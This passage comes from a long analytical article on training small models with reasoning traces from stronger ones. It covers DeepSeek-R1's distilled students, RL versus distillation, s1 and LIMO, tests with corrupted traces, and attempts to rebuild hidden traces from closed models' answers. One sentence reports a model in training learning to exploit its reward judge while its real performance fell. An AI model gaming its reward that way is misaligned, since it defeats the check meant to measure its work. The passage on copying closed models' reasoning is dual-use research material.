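| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 32.9 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek did not publish the students' scores before fine-tuning, so each model's exact gain can't be calculated from its results. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), DeepSeek's peer-reviewed article in Nature, reports that the students outperform the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The nearest published figure is 7.9% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, an older relative of the model on which the 7-billion-parameter student was built. That student scored 55.5%, so most of its score probably came from the fine-tuning.

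The gains were uneven. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but only about half as many programming problems. It started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and training on 211,000 programming examples apparently did not make up for that model's weakness in programming.

The 32-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher on AIME. Guo and colleagues' stage-by-stage results show that the unfinished version of R1 that wrote the traces scored 74.0%, only 1.4 points more than the student. DeepSeek also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same 800,000 examples, as a step towards the final R1, and that model scored 78.1%. A student can overtake its teacher this way because the training set contains only the teacher's successes.

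Single-attempt scores understate what some students could do. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it got 83.3% right, the same as the 32-billion student. It could often find the solution, but not reliably. RL is well suited to improving reliability, and DeepSeek reports that it produced significant further gains in the students, but gives no figures.

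Newer models have since beaten these scores. In May 2025, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 86% on AIME 2024. By the end of that year VibeThinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Weibo that is small enough to run on a phone, had reached about 80%, slightly more than the original 671-billion-parameter R1 scored in January. The exam no longer separates good models from one another.

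### Traces against RL on the same base model

To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek used RL to train the base model of the 32-billion-parameter student on mathematics, programming and science problems. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, for more than 10,000 steps, or over five million attempts in all.

The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt at a problem relative to the other attempts at it. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73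 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

| Test | After RL | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
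| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The original preprint and the revision that matches the Nature article give the same figures. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 25.6-point difference is nearly eight problems. Chance could account for a few of those, but the distilled model also scored higher on the three larger tests.

The scoring rule suggests why RL fell behind. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains no success about 98% of the time, so the model will rarely learn anything from that problem. In distillation, a single trace gives the model a complete solution to the same problem. The RL model got at most five million right-or-wrong verdicts from its five million attempts, while the distilled model had 4.3 billion tokens of text to predict.

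Smaller models had even more trouble with RL. In DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, RL didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the responses became repetitive as they grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, so RL can improve a model of that size. But the 7-billion-parameter student, which started from a newer model, scored more than twice as high after training on traces.

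### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment cannot show how much of the 26-point gap comes from visible traces, though the whole gap is often attributed to them. DeepSeek did not train a student on the same problems with the traces removed. Such a student would have resembled someone copying o1, who sees the written solution but not the reasoning before it.

One of DeepSeek's published training examples shows how much of the reasoning a written solution can contain. The problem defines a quantity for each whole number *n*, and the task is to find the *n* that makes this quantity a whole number too. The trace starts with a geometric picture, then switches to calculus and derives √(*n*⁴ + 289) for the quantity. After a comment that this looks too simple, it rechecks five steps. It then sets the quantity equal to a whole number *m*, rewrites the condition as (*m* − *n*²)(*m* + *n*²)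 = 289, gets *n* = 12, and checks that 12⁴ + 289 is 145². The written solution contains the same derivation and factoring but leaves out the recheck of the five steps and the final check.

A student trained on such solutions would still learn how to solve the problem, but not when to doubt a result. DeepSeek's experiment doesn't show which of these matters more for the final score.

The RL result comes from a single run with one method and a fixed budget. DeepSeek concludes only that RL on small models needs enormous computing power and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". The two models were also trained on different problems, so some of the difference between them may come from the problems rather than the traces.

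Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, removed this last difference by giving both methods the same questions. RL beat distillation in all but one case across several model families. Distillation followed by RL did best, though their resources limited this test to students with up to 3 billion parameters. For most students, the teacher was an RL-trained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the tests were easier than AIME. A student has less to gain from a teacher that is not much stronger. DeepSeek's teacher was much stronger, which probably explains part of the opposite result, so its 26-point gap should not be generalized to other comparisons of the two methods.

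Javaheri and colleagues also found that distillation did more than RL to raise the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. This fits the result for the 7-billion-parameter student, which scored much higher when its final answer was chosen by a vote among its attempts. It also means that anyone seriously trying to copy a model has no reason to use only one method, since training on traces widens the range of problems the copy can sometimes solve, and RL then makes it solve them more often.

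DeepSeek also had an advantage over outsiders because it owned the teacher model. It could sample as many responses as it liked, read every trace in full and start again if the results were poor. Producing the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 hours of processor time, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at $10,000. An outsider would have had to pay for each response and might have lost access after the first few thousand. But anyone with the traces and an answer key could have discarded the wrong answers and unreadable text in the same way.

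### R1-Zero

R1's own ability came from RL. Before R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base using GRPO, without fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, in separately marked sections. The reward depended on this format and on whether the final answer was correct, but not on the quality of the reasoning steps.

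Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, though the January 2025 preprint gave the final figure as 71.0%. The full o1 had scored 74%. R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The model had started to recheck its work and try other approaches, although this stage of training included no examples of doing so.

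The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. It could therefore produce plausible attempts, and RL could pick out and strengthen the good ones. The seven-digit multiplication experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues failed because the model lacked this starting point. DeepSeek's early trials with small models may have failed for the same reason.

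R1-Zero was hard to use because it switched between English and Chinese within a single trace and did badly at ordinary tasks such as following instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable traces. The resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME, lower than R1-Zero, and Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the set. RL raised the score to 74.0%, and the remaining stages raised it to 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero. The readable traces made R1 pleasant to use, but its skill at mathematics seems to have come almost entirely from RL.

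If this account is right, hiding o1's traces delayed DeepSeek very little. R1 matched the full o1 on AIME four months after o1-preview came out. OpenAI had told competitors what to try when it announced that it had used large-scale RL. Guo and colleagues conclude that the essential ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. Hiding traces doesn't keep competitors from getting any of these.

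The computing was also cheap for a company that already had a strong base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 processors for 198 hours, at an estimated rental cost of $202,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, so readable traces would have saved more than $202,000. But the base model was the larger expense, and o1's traces would not have replaced it.

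The traces are much more useful to someone with only a small model, because RL on small models fell well short of distillation. They are also more useful where answers are hard to check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL problems because they are hard to check. For open-ended tasks, it used a second model to judge how helpful a response was, but the model in training learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell. A provider whose model is good at hard-to-check tasks may therefore gain more from hiding its reasoning than OpenAI did in mathematics.

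### The dispute over R1's origins

R1-Zero is evidence about secrecy only if it learned without a rival's traces, which some have disputed from the start. According to Scientific American, media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs of OpenAI's models. Doing so would have broken OpenAI's terms and saved DeepSeek some of the work. Scientific American cites no published logs or matching text to support this belief.

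DeepSeek told the referees of its Nature article that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the article's supplement, it says the base model's training data consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of the base model's training.

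The supplement also reports that DeepSeek made the few thousand readable traces from R1-Zero's correct responses, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a conversational style. The January 2025 preprint had listed answers obtained by "directly prompting models" among the sources for these traces, but did not name the models.

DeepSeek has published R1's weights, samples of its data and a detailed method, but not the full training set, so outsiders cannot check the denial directly. The denial also covers only reasoning examples. Part of the general material in R1's training set came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, which could have had other sources.

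The best support for DeepSeek's account comes from other laboratories' attempts to replicate its method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the article, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had used no OpenAI examples, but that the replication results suggested the method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

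DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B partly to test the same question. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so its training data could not have included o1's reasoning. RL still raised its AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. This shows that long reasoning can develop without exposure to o1, though it cannot show what R1 was trained on.

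In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing several Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies say that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1, and that the campaign targeted reasoning among other abilities. They also call DeepSeek's published training costs misleading because the figures omit the value of the data taken from American models.

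The advisory names the models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3, but most of them came out too late for the original R1. Claude 3.7 appeared a month after R1, and Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 came later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period of "late 2024 and mid-2025" that the advisory gives. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time. The newer models could have contributed to the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the advisory does not distinguish those updates from the January release.

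The specific skills on the agencies' list include legal work, creative writing and acting as an agent, but not mathematics or contest programming, the skills R1 became known for. In discussing DeepSeek, the advisory includes no account records, request logs or matching outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI may have evidence they cannot publish, but for now readers have to take their conclusion on trust, as they do DeepSeek's statements about its training data.

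The two accounts are partly compatible. DeepSeek could have used American models' answers for writing and general tasks and still obtained R1's mathematical reasoning from its own RL. The agencies' list also does not include o1, the American reasoning model whose traces would have mattered most in late 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced ordinary visible answers, so even if DeepSeek trained the first R1 on those answers, it would not have copied a hidden trace.

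## Reasoning models trained on about a thousand traces

DeepSeek fine-tuned its small models on about 800,000 examples. In the same month, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher than o1-preview on competition mathematics. If so few traces are enough, someone copying a teacher model needs very little access to it. But a thousand examples seem too few to teach advanced mathematics, so it isn't obvious what the student got from them.

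### Choosing the questions for s1

The researchers collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included science olympiads, law school admission tests and crosswords. They sent every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose traces were still visible, and saved each trace and solution.

They then discarded failed requests, badly formatted questions and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496 questions. They took 384 of these directly from sources they trusted. They filled the other places by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, strongly favouring questions with long traces. The final set covers 50 subjects and has 4.7 million tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used.

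The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours. The table compares the thousand chosen traces with other selections from the same pool.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
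| The chosen 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the full pool took 394 processor-hours and brought no clear improvement. AIME has so few problems that the true effect there could be anywhere from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. The evenly spread thousand did worse than the chosen thousand, probably not by chance.

At inference time, when s1 was about to end its trace, the software blocked the ending and added the word "Wait". The model then kept reasoning and sometimes found a mistake. This raised its AIME score to 56.7%, above o1-preview's 44.6% and close to its teacher's 60.0%. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge, s1 scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

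A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's traces with traces from R1, an open model, for the same thousand questions. Without the trick, the new student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was held after s1's release, it scored 50.0%, compared with 26.7% for the original s1 and 49.6% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. The team already had these better traces when Google hid Gemini's raw ones.

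### More examples and other teachers

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer examples. The researchers started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that R1 and other strong models often failed to solve. They collected solutions from several models and human experts, then selected those that were clearly organised and included frequent checks of the work. The same Qwen model reached 57.1% on AIME 2024 after training on this set. When the researchers instead trained it on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions, its score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

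A small training set works better when its problems are hard. In a smaller test, Ye and colleagues trained the model on R1's solutions to 500 past AIME problems, and it scored 51.5%. When they used 500 easy problems instead, it scored about 16 points lower.

A smaller student model keeps improving with far more data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. With an early version of the set, which had 17,000 traces, such a model scored 14.3% on AIME 2024. Later versions raised the score to 29.3% with 114,000 traces, 60.7% with one million, and 69.0% with the final 1.2 million. The choice of questions also improved between versions, so size doesn't explain the whole rise. But when the researchers kept the method fixed, accuracy still rose as the set grew from 316 examples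 to 31,600.

The team asked the teacher each question 16 times, so the 1.2 million traces came from only about 75,000 questions. In tests with training sets of equal size, a student trained on many answers to fewer questions did about as well as one trained on single answers to more questions.

Guha and colleagues found that the weaker of two reasoning models was the better teacher for mathematics. They compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a collection of Indian engineering entrance exams. Yet students trained on QwQ's mathematics traces averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for those trained on R1's. One possible reason is that Alibaba made both QwQ and the student, so QwQ's text may be closer to what the student would already produce. The provider of the strongest model therefore doesn't necessarily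 have the traces that a copier would most want.

### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

Only 53.6% of the traces in s1's training set reached the right answer. The researchers knowingly left the wrong ones in because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none helped significantly.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces to see which parts mattered. They took 4,618 correct traces from a preview version of QwQ, altered them in different ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. Each trace was followed by a written solution, which the researchers left unchanged when they altered the order or choice of steps.

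| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Without sentences containing words like "wait" | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps taken from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |
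| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 13.3 | 49.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the original model's average, but its four scores average 54.2.)

When half of the digits in the traces were replaced, producing statements like 1 + 1 = 3, the student model still learned almost as well as from the correct versions. Presumably it could already do arithmetic and needed the traces for something else. The order of the steps mattered much more. A model trained on shuffled steps learned the words used in checking but not when to check. It began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

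The last row gives the comparison missing from DeepSeek's experiment. The student trained only on the written solutions ended up slightly worse than before training. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports a similar loss for a smaller Qwen model, whose MATH-500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on R1's answers alone. So for a copier who relies on simple fine-tuning, the entire gain came from the visible trace. But the experiment with random digits suggests that the trace need not be accurate, which helps a copier who wants to use a reconstructed trace instead.

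*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) later compared models trained on correct solutions with models trained on incorrect ones, by feeding them identical reasoning and measuring how similar their internal activity was. It reports that both had moved away from the original model in a way consistent with a shared pattern of reasoning.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati, who doubts that raw traces explain much, tested a more extreme case with his group. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), they trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always continues from the most promising one. Each line of a trace records a cell that A* added to its list or finished with, so a program can check whether the trace is valid.

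A model trained on 500,000 examples with solutions only solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. When the training examples also included A* traces, it solved 79.9%. The researchers then paired each maze and its correct solution with the trace from a different maze. The model trained on these swapped traces solved 83.3%, although it never wrote a valid trace. On a second, cave-like type of maze, the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2%, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%.

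The researchers speculate that an irrelevant trace helps because its tokens act as an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely, even if they are meaningless. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces, then recovered as the share approached 100%. This suggests that the model benefits from traces that are all of the same kind, whether or not they are relevant.

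This only appears to contradict the result with steps from other problems, which left Qwen worse than before. Li, Cao and colleagues mixed steps from different traces, which made the text incoherent, while Valmeekam and colleagues moved whole traces that were still coherent. Mazes may also be a special case. In the multiplication experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the model used the numbers in its trace to compute the answer, and an irrelevant trace couldn't have supplied them. The maze result shows that a trace can be useful without being relevant, but it probably doesn't show that relevance never matters.

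### Traces too long for the student

Small models can do worse when trained on long traces than on short ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The long traces came from the QwQ preview and the short ones from an ordinary Qwen chat model. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

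| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama students showed the same change between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest models also learned more from a small teacher than from a large one of the same family.

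A student model's size may matter less than its earlier training. Training on long traces hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics much less than it hurt the general model of the same size. DeepSeek's smallest student started from this kind of specialised model and was trained on about 100 times as many examples, which may be why it did so well on AIME.

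Someone training a small model by imitation can also adjust the training data. When Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one long trace with every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. But *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites newer work in which small students got much worse after training on even a few long traces, and in which the strongest teacher did not always help.

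### New ability, or ability the student already had

The traces might teach the student an ability it lacked, or they might draw out one it had acquired in pretraining, its original training on vast amounts of text. Muennighoff and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that Qwen had already seen a great deal of reasoning and that the thousand traces merely activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which retells the s1 experiment, goes further and argues that the small number of examples shows the ability was already there.

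The number of traces alone cannot show this, because one good trace can teach a new rule, such as the Gregorian calendar's test for whether a century year is a leap year. A better argument comes from an experiment in which Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same design and number of parameters as the newer Qwen, but its pretraining included a smaller amount of good material on mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with the newer model's 57.1%. Because the traces were identical, the 47-point difference must come from differences between the models before this training.

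Sampling a model many times also shows what it can already do. A model that solves a problem in 15% of its attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Li, Cao and colleagues let several models answer olympiad problems repeatedly before fine-tuning and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. After fine-tuning, the models did about as well with one attempt per problem as they had with 2 to 16 attempts before. Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from the traces. So fine-tuning mostly made the models reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

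Some results are harder to explain as traces drawing out an ability the model already had. The maze models had no pretraining, so they had no earlier ability to draw out, yet traces still raised their accuracy from 10% to 80%. Guha and colleagues' student models kept improving up to a million examples, far more than drawing out an existing ability should take. Distillation also widened the range of problems that Javaheri and colleagues' student models could sometimes solve, which a gain in reliability alone would not do. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's nearly doubled s1's score on AIME 2025, but the gain was only seven problems, and a better teacher might simply be better at drawing out existing ability.

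The two explanations probably apply to different student models. A strong model seems to need about a thousand traces to start working at length and checking itself, using mathematics it already knows. A weaker model also has to learn some of the mathematics, which takes many more examples. A cleaner test would be to find problems that a student model never solves in thousands of attempts, then count how many it solves after fine-tuning.

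### The false promise of imitation, two years on

In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using as much as 150 million tokens, about 30 times the text in s1's training set. The imitations learned ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters at first thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning showed that they had closed little or none of the accuracy gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

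By 2025, the copied text included long traces with checks and changes of approach, whereas ChatGPT's answers had shown only finished results. The experiment with deleted steps suggests that s1 would also have gained little from finished results alone. The student models were also much stronger. Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that developers of open models should focus on building stronger base models, and the comparison between the two Qwen models supports this. Their warning about style is still relevant, since the model trained on shuffled steps wrote "Wait" constantly but solved few extra problems.

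### What limits on queries can protect

A copier could collect a thousand traces in a month by sending about three questions a day from each of ten accounts. A provider could hardly set a limit low enough to prevent this without also stopping ordinary customers. The published totals understate how many questions the teams sent to their teacher models. The s1 researchers collected 59,029 traces before choosing a thousand, and a thousand chosen at random worked much less well. But they could have removed the easy questions before sending any to Gemini, because that filter used only the Qwen models. Ye and colleagues needed just 500 old exam problems and R1's solutions to get above 50% on AIME.

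Limits are more useful against someone with a small or weak model. Getting a 7-billion-parameter student to 69% took 1.2 million traces, and a provider is much more likely to notice requests on that scale.

Hiding a provider's traces stops both kinds of copier from training on them. But someone with a strong student model loses little if the traces only draw out ability the student already has, because any coherent traces of the right kind may work. R1's traces worked better than Gemini's, and QwQ's worked better than R1's. The student's owner could also use RL, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

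All of these experiments used mathematics, code, science or mazes, where researchers can check the answers. The students' pretraining data also included a lot of text about most of these subjects. If a method is new to the student, the traces have no existing knowledge of it to elicit. A thousand visible traces might be enough to reveal such a method, in which case a limit on queries would do little to protect it.

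## Rebuilding traces from answers and summaries: the GPT-5.4 mini experiment

A student model can learn from traces with half of their digits wrong, and some small models learned from traces for a different problem. A student might therefore learn almost as well from an invented trace that leads plausibly to a closed model's answer as from the hidden one. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* and concluded that hiding traces does not by itself stop anyone from copying a model's reasoning ability.

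### From the answer back to a trace

The method needs a surrogate, a model whose traces are open, such as R1. Its outputs provide many examples of a question, an answer and the trace that connects them. A model trained on these examples learns to write a trace from the question and answer, with or without a summary. Zhang and colleagues then gave this model questions and answers from a teacher whose traces are hidden. It wrote a trace for each pair, and they trained the student on the results.

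Suppose a closed model returns 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, along with the three divisions. A model trained on thousands of R1's traces would probably spell out the subtractions and might add a check by factoring, since R1 often checks its work. But nothing in the closed model's output shows that it factored first, or that it wrote 157 by mistake and corrected it. The rebuilt trace is a plausible route to the answer, but may be completely different from the original.

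Zhang and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether their rebuilt traces resemble the real traces of a closed model, but argue that this makes no practical difference as long as the student improves. That is true if the goal is a general gain in ability, but anyone who wants the student to learn the teacher's own habits will get the surrogate's instead.

Rebuilding also depends on the surrogate having shown how to solve problems of the same kind. In the parity problem, the answer is a single bit, which is compatible with half of the possible sequences of running parities. A model that doesn't know the secret positions can only guess the rest of the trace. Rebuilding therefore doesn't contradict the hardness theorems. Where it works, it does so because the hidden teacher's methods are similar to ones that open models already use.

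### The test on R1

Outsiders cannot compare a closed model's rebuilt traces with the real ones, so Zhang and colleagues first treated R1 as if its traces were hidden. Their surrogate was R1-Distill, a much weaker model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. It scored 32.6% on JEEBench, a set of problems from Indian engineering entrance exams, compared with 87.1% for R1.

The rebuilt traces scored 53 against R1's real ones on a measure of shared tokens that runs from 0 to 100. A model asked to invent the traces, without training, scored 35, and its traces were a fifth as long. But the surrogate, R1-Distill, had learned its style from R1, so the supposedly hidden traces had already influenced it. An unrelated surrogate would probably have produced less similar text.

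The table gives the scores of two students, a Qwen and a Llama model, from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| Training text | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers with summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| The surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
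| Rebuilt traces | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| R1's real traces | 79.8 | 44.8 | 64.4 | 28.1 |

In this test, rebuilt traces worked better than anything else that someone copying a closed model would have had, but clearly worse than real traces. On JEEBench, the Llama student got about two thirds of the gain it would have got from real traces, and the Qwen student about half. On MATH-500, the Llama student got about a third of that gain and the Qwen student almost none. Hiding the traces would have preserved a good part of R1's advantage here.

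The summaries made a difference. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the traces from the answers alone, the Qwen student scored 66.4% on MATH-500, lower than before training, and 29.7% on JEEBench. So with this weak surrogate, a provider that also withheld the summaries would have lost very little to imitation.

### Ten thousand queries to GPT-5.4 mini

The March version then tested GPT-5 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, and the revised version uses its successor, GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries for 10,000 questions, at a cost of about $173. They rebuilt the traces twice, once with R1 as the surrogate and once with the weak R1-Distill. The table shows the results for the Qwen student.

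| Training text | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| Traces rebuilt with R1 as the surrogate | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 |

Training on the summaries made the student perform much worse, probably because a summary mentions steps without carrying them out. A student that imitates "I check the remainders" writes that sentence in place of the calculation and then has to guess the result. The same summaries can still be useful as clues for a model that writes out the missing steps, as they were in the R1 test.

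With R1 as the surrogate, training on rebuilt traces raised the student's JEEBench score 15.4 points above the untrained model's. The gain over the student trained on answers alone was slightly larger. These gains came from fine-tuning alone, and *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* describes RL as a possible further stage of attacks that copy a model this way.

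### The hidden teacher's share of the gain

The last row of the table weakens the case that this experiment got around OpenAI's hiding of its reasoning traces. R1's own traces, which anyone can collect, gave the student the same JEEBench score as the rebuilt traces, so a copier would have done as well on that test without using OpenAI's models.

On MATH-500, the rebuilt traces were ahead by 3.8 points, or 19 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. In the March version, where GPT-5 mini was the hidden teacher, the order was reversed, with 79.8% for R1's own traces and 77.6% for the rebuilt ones. The score for R1's own traces fell by 7.6 points between the two versions, twice the 3.8-point gap. The Llama student did better with R1's own traces in both versions. In March it scored 64.4% on MATH-500 with R1's traces and 52.4% with the rebuilt ones.

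When R1-Distill, a weaker surrogate, replaced R1, the gain over the untrained student fell from 15.4 points to 3.3 on JEEBench and from 4.8 to 2.0 on MATH-500. GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries were equally available in both cases, so most of the improvement depended on having a strong open model to learn from rather than on the hidden teacher's answers and summaries.

The hidden teacher did contribute something. In the March version, training on the weak surrogate's own traces lowered the Qwen student to 63.2% on MATH-500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. The student scored about 10 and 12 points higher when trained on traces that the same surrogate helped rebuild from a better model's answers. So if a copier had only a weak open model, using the closed model's answers would prevent that loss and add a small gain.

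Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong surrogate's traces can be as good as rebuilt ones. They argue that rebuilding should matter most when the hidden teacher is much stronger than any open model, or better at the particular task. This is reasonable, since open models already supply traces for the problems they can solve, but they did not test it with such a teacher. R1 roughly matched GPT-5 mini, scoring 91.6% against 92.0% on MATH-500 and 87.1% against 82.4% on JEEBench. R1-Distill was far weaker than the teacher, but it produced only small gains, which hardly show that rebuilding works best when the gap is large.

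A direct test would use problems that the closed model solves and every open model fails, even after many attempts. These are also the hardest problems to rebuild traces for. Knowing the answer helps with some of them, since it is much easier to show that 8,051 is 83 × 97 than to find the factors. With others, such as a long proof with a single unexpected idea, a writer who doesn't understand the idea may produce a trace that sounds right but skips the difficult step.

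The March version did find that more queries to GPT-5 mini helped with math. With R1 as the surrogate, the Qwen student's MATH-500 score was 67.0% with 5,000 queries, 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. Its score on programming problems fell slightly. More of R1's own traces might have helped just as much, so this result doesn't separate GPT-5 mini's contribution from R1's either.

### Traces written by someone who knows the answer

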